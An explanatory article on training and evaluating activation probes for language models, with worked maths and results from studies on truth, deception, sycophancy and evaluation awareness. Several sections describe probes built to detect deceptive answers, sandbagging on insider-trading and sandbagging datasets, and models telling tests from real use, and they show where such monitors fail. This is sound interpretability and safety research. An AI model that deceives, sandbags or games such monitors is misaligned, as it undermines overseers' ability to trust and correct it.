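# Linear and cross-layer probes: reading abstract concepts from a language model's activations

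## What does a probe read inside a language model?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. It detects a property such as whether a statement is true or whether the model will get a question wrong. The probe changes neither the model's weights (the numbers set when the model was trained) nor its output. Probes attract interest largely because a model's false statements read as fluently as its true ones, so the output alone can be a poor guide to the truth. The usual probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer of the model at one point in the text. A cross-layer probe combines numbers from two or more layers.

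### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each identifier and revises these vectors over a series of layers. It then uses the last token's revised vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

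Today's language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sports and animals, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The second part is a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

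$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling operation. Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that come into the layer and $h_\ell$ for the vectors that leave it. If one substitutes backwards through the layers, $h_\ell$ turns out to be the starting vectors $h_0$ plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They point out that information, once added, persists until some later layer actively deletes it. So the vectors at neighbouring layers overlap a good deal, which matters later for the question of whether reading several of them is worth the trouble.

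The vectors for one text can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Each cell holds one vector, the activation at that layer and token. The smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a 20-token question fills 240 cells with 184,320 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen2.5-14B has 48, and GPT-3 has 96. In large models, each vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

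The cells differ in how much of the text they can reflect. In a GPT-type model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five. Only the last column depends on the whole text. Rows from early layers are still close to the individual tokens, while rows from later layers can incorporate more context.

### A classifier beside the model

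Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard definition. Let $f$ be the original model, $x$ a text and $f_\ell(x)$ the activation at layer $\ell$. A probe is a second function $g$ that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a guess $\hat z$ about some property $z$ of the text. In practice a researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand texts, saves the activation from the same cell each time (the last token at layer 16, say), attaches a label to each saved vector, and fits $g$ to the labels. A linear probe has the form

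$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

where $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the entries of the activation and a high score $s$ means "property present". The weights $w$, taken together, are the probe's direction in the space of activations; the various training recipes are different ways of choosing $w$ and $b$.

Keeping $f$ fixed is essential. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze the weights of the model they studied so that its internal representations could not change to suit the probing task. If they had trained the model and the probe together, a good score would have shown what the model could learn to represent rather than what it already represented.

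Researchers can get a model's verdict on a statement by probing its activations or by using its output. To use the output, they put the question in the prompt and either read the answer or compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) calls this querying and shows that it can disagree with probing. In one example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives a high probability to "yes", while a linear probe on its activations outputs "no".

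A probe that outperforms a model's output shows that the activations contain usable information that the output, under that prompt, did not express, but it is weak evidence that the model knows the answer and hides it. Liu and colleagues found little evidence of such concealment in the two models they tested, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. On a set of true and false factual claims, querying GPT-J gave the right answer 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, the two were nearly equal, at 61.8% for querying and 62.5% for the probe. Most disagreements were on items where the probe or the query gave a low-confidence answer. The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the query gets none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL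 further on correct question-and-answer pairs, querying the retrained model beat the probe by 4.0 points on the factual claims and 6.9 on science questions, though it lost by 1.7 on the web-search questions.

### What makes a concept abstract

Some properties of a text are easy to recover from its words alone. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, ranging from superficial to fairly deep, and also tested simple word-counting classifiers that had no access to a network's internal vectors. A word counter identified which of 1,000 chosen words a sentence contained with 97.8% accuracy. It identified the tense of the main verb with 77.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share that tense. A harder task was to spot sentences whose two halves the researchers had swapped, such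 as "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The word counter scored 50.5% on this task, compared with an estimated 85% for human readers.

Truth, knowledge and sincerity are even less visible in the text, because the same words can have different labels in different cases. "The shop is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight. A large model may correctly answer a question about an obscure treaty that a small model gets wrong, so whether "the model will get this right" depends on both the model and the question. "I sold the shares before I heard the news" can be an honest report or a lie. The labels therefore have to come from outside the sentence. Truth labels come from the facts, knowledge labels from marking the model's answers, and sincerity labels from a scenario that specifies what the speaker had reason to think.

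A probe can still score well by finding a shortcut. If the true statements in a dataset mention more famous places than the false ones, for example, the probe may only be detecting fame. Its score means little until we know how far it exceeds the score anyone could reach from the text alone. A second safeguard is to test the probe on a different subject. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can identify across different instances and contexts, so a probe that has found truth should recognise true statements about chemistry after training on statements about geography.

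### Scoring a probe, at home and away

Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on questions about capital cities to give high scores when the model's answer is correct. The table shows invented scores for five new answers about capitals and five answers to sums.

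| Test items | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Sums | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The three correct and two wrong answers about capitals make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Only one pair is out of order, with the correct answer at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.6. AUROC uses no threshold, and adding 10 to every score would not change it. That makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide errors that matter to a user. A threshold of 0.5 would misclassify two of the five answers about capitals. When positive cases are rare, even a probe with an excellent AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, fewer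 than one alarm in fifty is real.

The second row of the table shows an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. The probe ranked answers about capitals well but does no better than chance on sums, so it learned something specific to correct answers about capitals.

Real probes can fail in this way. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then tested the probes on three other datasets, which covered science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.90 on TruthfulQA to an average of 0.66 on the other three. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.93 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing because the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. On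 a further dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, yet a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The activations therefore did contain the information, but along a direction nearly at right angles to the first. Training on several datasets together recovered much of the lost performance in the larger models.

This is why recent work relies so heavily on out-of-distribution results. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) is typical. It trains a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on role-playing scenarios, then tests it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A search guided by labels from the test data found 8 to 15 components of the activations on which the role-play probe nearly matched one trained on the test data. Simpler ways of ranking the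 components did not find them. So a good direction existed, but it would have been hard to find with only role-play examples.

AUROC also allows a fairer comparison of probing with querying. Cho and colleagues compared a simple probe, which measures whether an activation lies closer to the average correct or the average incorrect answer, with the probability the model itself assigns to an answer being true. On Qwen2-7B, the two performed about equally well on ordinary questions, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the probe and 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's probability. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the probe scored 0.93 and the model's probability 0.48. Reading activations seems to help mainly where the model is confidently wrong. The researchers used ready-made answers, and they leave open whether the result holds for answers the model writes itself.

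### From image networks to truth

Linear probes were developed in several places, though recent papers often credit them to Alain and Bengio. Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 studies, in which Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the internal states of a translation system. At about the same time, Alain and Bengio proposed the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without affecting it.

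Alain and Bengio's main result was that a linear probe's error fell with depth. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between. A layer cannot add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, so the later layers must have rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum could use. Alain and Bengio also gave an early warning that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

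Early work on language mostly probed for grammar. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that parts of speech became readable in the earliest layers, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the earlier layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to "organisation", meaning the team, only after the layers where the probes identified Toronto as the object of "smoked".

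From about 2022, probes began to target the truth of statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values, without using any labels. Across 6 models and 10 question-answering datasets, this method beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on labelled true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes could fail on inputs as simple as negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described the aim as determining whether a model believes a given statement to be true. They suggested that the probes that failed on negations might have learned other features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. *Probing and Steering for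 Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites that criticism as its reason for ranking transfer to new data above accuracy on familiar data.

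## How is a linear probe trained?

A researcher usually trains a linear probe by fitting a separate set of weights to the labelled activations of each layer. The researcher then uses held-out examples (examples not used in the fitting) to choose which layer to keep and what score counts as a detection. The fitting takes a few lines of code with standard software. Most mistakes come from poorly chosen examples or from using the same examples for two purposes.

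### Labelled examples

A probe can learn any difference between the two classes, so the training examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Contrast pairs come closest to this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains its deception probes on 306 true facts, each of which appears twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. The assistant's reply stops five words before the end of the fact ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so the model could still finish it truthfully or not. The two replies are identical, and the probe reads only their tokens. If it also read the instruction, it could separate the classes by the words "honest" and "deceptive".

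Examples with and without the concept can't have identical wording when the concept lies in the reply itself. For sycophancy, the same study uses examples in which a professor makes a false claim, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or names the right country. A probe could separate these replies just by detecting agreement, so the researchers added replies that agree with a professor who is right, which make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. They did not measure how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from correct agreement, so detecting agreement may still account for part of the score.

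Labels often correlate with topic. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, gives the example of one cluster of questions about liver metastases and another about parking, which a probe could grade from the topic alone. The remedy is to pair each question with a higher-grade variant on the same topic, and to keep each topic cluster entirely within one of the training, validation or evaluation sets.

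Texts written by a language model can also contain words that give away their label. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes requests, but particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart in the first batch. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write requests for each situation in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples that words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away.

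Length and layout can be just as misleading. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes to separate test questions from ordinary users' requests. The median test question had 248 characters and the median request 113, so Devbunova matched the two sets by length, dividing the test questions into 30 length bins and drawing equally many requests from each bin. This gave 1,076 examples of each kind. The probe still relied largely on format. It labelled 94.5% of users' requests as tests when a language model had rewritten them in the format of a benchmark, and it recognised none of the test questions phrased as conversation. Adding both kinds of mismatched prompt to the training data cut the false alarms to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised all the conversational test questions. However, this second evaluation was easier because its prompts came from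 the same four sources as the new probe's training data.

Matching on length can also leave other shortcuts. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed for how often a given letter occurs in a word. Longer words tend to have higher counts, so they balanced word length across the answers, and length alone then predicted the count only 27% of the time. But which letter was asked about predicted the count 46% of the time, since about half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about "e", and the number of repeated letters in the word predicted it 59% of the time.

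### Rare classes and repeated items

With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but useless. To correct for the imbalance, we can discard negatives until the classes are the same size, or keep them all and multiply the loss on each positive example by 99 so that both classes have the same total weight.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared balanced training with training on all the negatives, for spam emails (1,750 negatives) and for dishonest answers (340 negatives). With 1 to 10 positives, keeping every negative raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. On text messages, the email probes gained only 0.012 from the extra negatives with 1 to 10 positives,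 and lost 0.011 with 50 to 150. So the extra negatives seem worth keeping when positives are very scarce, at least if the probe will be used on similar data. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

Duplicates across the training and test data inflate a probe's score, because the probe can memorise an item in training and then be tested on it. Acharya and colleagues saw an extreme case when they probed Qwen3-8B for a word's most frequent letter, using a pool of about 100 words. Accuracy was 100% when the same word could appear in both training and test data. When it could not, accuracy was 36%, against 31% for always guessing the most common answer. The 36% figure was too pessimistic, because removing the overlap left only about 26 words to train on. With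 a 6,000-word vocabulary and no overlap, the probe reached 85%, against 26% for guessing.

The order of data preparation also matters. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, removed duplicate word pairs and split the rest into training and test sets so that no word's base form appeared in both. They then put each pair into three template sentences. If they had created the sentences before splitting, copies of the same pair could have landed in both sets.

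### Running the model

The researcher next runs the model on every text and saves its activations, often at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, or at the full stop that ends a statement. Some probes average the activations over several tokens instead. Storage is rarely a problem with one token per text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with activations of 4,096 entries each, so 2,000 texts give 262 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Saving every token of 100-token texts would take a hundred times as much space.

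It is easy to read the wrong token. Software that processes texts in batches pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, on the left for some models and on the right for others. Acharya and colleagues at first assumed the padding was on the right, but for Gemma-2 it was on the left. They noticed the mistake because Gemma-2-9B appeared to identify the first letter of a word correctly 10% of the time when they scored its answer at the position they had assumed, and 100% of the time when they let it write freely.

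The wording around each text also affects the activations. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) probed for environmental, social and governance themes in sentences from company reports and news articles. When they tried seven wrappers (fixed prompts around each sentence) on the governance data, the accuracy of a last-token probe varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. A researcher who tries several wrappers therefore needs held-out data to choose among them.

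Most researchers then standardise each entry of the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Otherwise an entry with small values would need a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty described below would keep that weight small.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation of the positive training examples and $\mu_-$ the average of the negative ones. The simplest probe uses the difference of means as its direction:

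$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

This subtraction needs no optimisation and has no settings to tune. With contrast pairs, it cancels anything the two texts contribute equally to the activations.

The difference of means ignores how the entries vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Fisher in 1936, corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$. To compute $\Sigma$, one subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class, then records how much each entry still varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The corrected direction is

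$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Logistic regression finds its weights by trial and improvement instead. It turns the probe's score $s(h)$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise over $N$ examples with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1:

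$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(s(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(h_i))\big)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Confident mistakes increase the sum the most. A positive example adds 0.13 if its score is 2 and 2.13 if its score is −2. The last term is the penalty, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty matters because an activation often has more entries than there are training examples, and then many different directions separate those examples perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit can keep lowering its loss by making the weights larger, and it will rely on chance patterns in the training set.

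If the penalty $\alpha$ is very large, logistic regression's direction approaches the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that unpenalised logistic regression finds the corrected direction, given unlimited data and noise with the same covariance in both classes. The penalty therefore roughly controls how far the fit moves from the difference of means towards the corrected direction.

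### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Within each class, each entry follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the correlation between the two entries is 0.8. The class averages are $\mu_+ = (1, 0)$ and $\mu_- = (0, 0)$, so they differ only in $h_1$.

The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, so this probe scores each example by $h_1$ and ignores $h_2$. For the corrected direction, we need the covariance matrix and its inverse:

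$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\Sigma^{-1}$ by $(1, 0)$ gives $(2.78, -2.22)$. The length of a direction does not affect the ranking, so we can divide by 2.78 and use $(1, -0.8)$. The corrected score is then $h_1 - 0.8h_2$. Its average still differs by 1 between the classes, but its variance within each class is

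$$1 + 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36,$$

which makes its standard deviation 0.6.

The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores has a mean of 1, which is the gap between the class averages, and a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d'$ is that gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

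| | Difference of means | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Score | $h_1$ | $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ |
| Gap between class averages | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.6 |
| $d'$ | 1 | 1.67 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.88 |

$h_2$ helps because it measures the noise that it shares with $h_1$, even though it has the same distribution in both classes and would score an AUROC of 0.5 alone. Suppose a negative example is at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and a positive one is at $(0, -1)$. The difference of means scores them 1.5 and 0, which is the wrong order. The negative example's high $h_2$ suggests that its $h_1$ is high because of noise. After the correction, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, so the positive example ranks higher.

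The correction depends on the noise in $h_1$ and $h_2$ staying correlated. If they were uncorrelated in a new dataset, subtracting $0.8h_2$ would only add noise. The corrected score would have a variance of 1.64 and an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.76 of the plain difference. In this example, the correction helps only when the correlation is above 0.4.

### Which rule to use

The corrected direction works better when the test data closely resembles the training data, and the plain difference is safer when the noise may change. *The Geometry of Truth* uses the corrected direction for held-out statements from the training dataset and the plain difference for every other dataset. The correction also needs many examples. For activations with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries. Adding a small constant to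 its diagonal makes it invertible, though the estimate may still be poor.

Logistic regression is a common default for detection. It can exploit shared noise without a separate estimate of $\Sigma$, and the penalty limits overfitting when there are few examples. However, it adds a setting, $\alpha$, that must be tuned.

The choice can make a large difference. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a developer asking for JSON (a data format) and a user asking for prose. They then used probes at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. At its best layer, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected direction. A classifier that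 saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 0.80, almost as high as the difference of means. The difference of means was also nearly at right angles to the other two directions. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel), it averaged 0.02 with the corrected direction and 0.07 with logistic regression.

A direction that detects a concept well may not work well for intervention. On four of the conflicts, the model normally followed the developer in 13% of its intelligible answers. Adding the corrected direction to the activations raised this only to 16%, even though that direction separated the classes best at the layer in question. Adding the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the difference of means worked better for intervention. The researchers tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat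 false statements as true, and scored the result from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13.

This may be because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid noise, as in the worked example, so the direction no longer points along the concept itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* finds a similar split for deception and high-stakes requests, with logistic regression detecting them best on new data and the difference of means having more effect on the model's own judgement of a text. The pattern reverses for sycophancy.

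### Choosing the layer

Researchers don't know in advance which layer is best for reading a given concept, so they usually run a layer sweep, in which they fit a probe at every layer, or at an evenly spaced selection, and compare the results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) covers 80 layers and six training datasets, for a total of 480 probes.

Reporting the test accuracy of whichever layer's probe scores highest tends to overstate that probe's true accuracy. Suppose that probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher measures each one on 200 test examples. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 86%, which is 6 points above the true accuracy by chance alone.

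To avoid this, a researcher must choose the layer using separate data from the data used for the final score. They can set aside a validation set for the choice, or use cross-validation within the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses this method, keeping both members of each contrast pair in the same part, and selects the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. Of 32 layers, it chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes requests. The exact choice hardly mattered for deception, where every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996.

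When data are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can be used instead. Its outer loop holds out part of the data for the final score, and its inner loop uses only the remaining data to choose the layer, the penalty and any other settings. Strictly speaking, even the standardisation should be redone inside the inner loop. In *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about authorship, redoing every step strictly changed $d'$ by −0.03 on average, with a range from −0.20 to +0.12. In the worked example, a change of 0.03 in $d'$ would move the AUROC by less than 0.01.

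The bias from choosing the layer is usually modest in language models. Acharya and colleagues measured it across 16 models, with 12 layers in each. They divided the words into three parts and, for each test part, chose the layer that did best on the other two. Choosing the layer that did best on the test part itself raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. The probes used to choose the layer for each test part had trained partly on that part, so the procedure was not fully nested and the true bias could be somewhat larger. The measured bias is far below the 6 points in the invented example, probably because neighbouring layers have similar activations and make similar errors.

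Choosing the layer on test data can inflate scores much more in other settings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, found that it raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this bias.

Small datasets make it harder to tell which layer is best. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) probed for five personality traits with only 60 questionnaire statements, training on 59 and testing on the remaining one, once for each statement. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error with 60 items is about 5 points, so the layer with the highest accuracy may be highest by chance. Harada and Hamada used that layer to decide where to intervene, which is less risky than reporting its accuracy as the probe's accuracy.

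A bias of one or two points is small compared with how far probes' scores drop on new kinds of data, but it can change which of two closely matched probes scores higher. If a researcher picks the best single layer on the test set and then compares its probe with a cross-layer probe, the single-layer probe has an unfair advantage.

### Setting a threshold

A probe used to raise an alarm needs a threshold. For the difference of means, the threshold is usually the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). In the worked example, the midpoint is 0.5 for both directions and gives 69% accuracy for the plain difference and 80% for the corrected one. For logistic regression, the natural threshold is a probability of 0.5.

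A researcher can also search for the best threshold, but again not on the test data. Hazenoot and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule for concept vectors, a related method that scores activations by their similarity to learned directions. Choosing the threshold on the test data instead of a validation set raised accuracy by 0.013 on average and by 0.038 at most.

The midpoint is a poor threshold when positives are rare or false alarms are a serious problem. Researchers can instead choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5%, they score a set of negative examples and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it.

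Such a threshold may not give the same false-positive rate on new data, even when the direction still separates the classes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits a probe in each of 20 domains and tests it in the other 19. The AUROC was at least 0.79 for all 380 combinations and on average nearly as high as in the training domain. But thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in the other domains, and more than 25% in the worst 5% of cases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a smaller shift. With a threshold that 10% of general text scored above, 3.8% of number-heavy answers and 12.7% of chat instructions did too. A change of topic or style can shift all the scores together, which changes the false-positive rate but not the AUROC. Resetting the threshold with examples from the new domain corrects this.

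### Testing elsewhere

The last step is to test the finished probe on out-of-distribution data, with its layer and threshold fixed. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*, three of the five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs from the training recipe. The best score was 0.992 on a dataset with a similar design, in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the scenario differs, and 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the answers differ. The AUROC of every high-stakes probe was between 0.20 and 0.28 lower on real conversations than on synthetic requests.

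More varied training data can narrow the gap. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on statements about cities transferred better when the training data also included the negated statements. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on that association to predict truth. Adding a few labelled examples from the data the probe will be used on can also help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes with as few as 32.

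### What it costs

Fitting a probe takes little compute because the language model needs no training. Hazenoot and colleagues needed a median of 43 minutes per model and theme, on three to five consumer graphics cards, to process 2,000 sentences and fit probes repeatedly at nearly every layer. Labeling the sentences can take more work than fitting the probe, though a small number of labels may be enough. Hazenoot and colleagues' probe matched the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers in 8 of 12 combinations of model and theme with 100 labels, and in 11 of 12 with 250.

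Using a probe adds little computation if the model is already running for its users. For an activation of 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs billions. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probes used about a million times less computation than a separate language model that reads the same conversations. With false alarms limited to 1%, however, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They therefore suggest running the probe on everything and sending only the uncertain cases to the language model. This combination outperformed either method alone for the same amount of computation.

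## Why do most probes use a linear rule, one layer and one token?

For a 100-token text, Llama-3.1-8B computes 13.1 million activation entries (32 layers × 100 tokens × 4,096 entries per activation). A linear probe that read them all would need 13.1 million weights, or more than 6,000 for each text in a training set of 2,000. The usual probe reads one activation, so it needs only 4,096 weights and a constant. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), a typical example, represents validity and plausibility each by a difference of means, computed at a single layer and the last token before the model gives its answer. The linear rule, the single layer and the last token are separate choices, and some have stronger reasons behind them than others.

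### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for a linear rule is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from 5 by the end of 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. One counterexample is enough to refute its strong version, that every concept the network uses is a direction. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is very hard to refute but gives little assurance that a new concept, or the same concept in a new model, will be one.

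Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the idea precise for concepts that can change in isolation, such as the gender of a word. They distinguished three things that "linear" can mean:

- The vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as the vectors for "man" and "woman", and so on for all such pairs.
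- A linear probe on the activation gives the probability of the concept.
- Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They then proved that these properties are connected at the model's output. The step from word pairs to probes is short. Let $\lambda$ be the final activation, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the vector that the model stores for the output word $y$. The model gives each word a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$, so

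$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If the difference for every male–female pair is a positive multiple of one direction $\bar\gamma$, the right-hand side is $\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$ for some positive $\alpha$. This is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, the same form that logistic regression fits. We can therefore get a working probe from the word pairs without any labelled texts.

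Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, capitals of countries and translations between languages. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction they computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. To test intervention, they gave the model "Long live the", which it would normally continue with "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

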